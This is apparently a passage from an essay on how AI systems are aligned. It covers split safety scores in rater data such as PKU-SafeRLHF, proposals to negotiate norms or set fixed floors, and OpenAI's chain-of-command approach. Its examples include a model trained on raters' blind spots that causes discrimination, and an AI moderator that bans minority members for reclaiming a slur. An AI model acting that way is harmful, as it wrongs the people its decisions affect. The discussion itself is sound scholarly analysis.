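Splitting the score also makes it easier to measure what raters did. PKU-SafeRLHF contains both separate and combined judgments. Researchers can use such data to check how often an overall choice conflicts with a safety verdict, and whether that changes after raters study the guidelines. The answer will differ between projects, and researchers can't infer it from a developer's decision to split the score.

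Separate scoring has no bearing on what AI ought to be aligned with. A developer could build a separate score for a bad rule, such as one against criticising the company, and raters could apply it flawlessly. Honest judgments by a good standard can also go wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most raters don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, a model trained on their judgments of harm will almost certainly cause some. Their case for norms rests on other grounds, including how people's preferences change over time and conflict. They want everyone with a stake in an AI system to negotiate the standards it follows.

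*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) also rejects preferences as the target, but objects that a negotiation among people with harmful values may endorse those values. It proposes a fixed floor that no system may violate, even though this rules out many preferences people actually have. Edelman and colleagues doubt that written principles are enough, because plain text lacks the structure needed to reason reliably about new cases. One of their examples is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur.

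OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* takes another position, that models should follow a chain of command, which includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, even when some people disagree with the result. It argues that OpenAI would otherwise be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. A developer could hold any of these views whether it trains with a single score or many separate ones.
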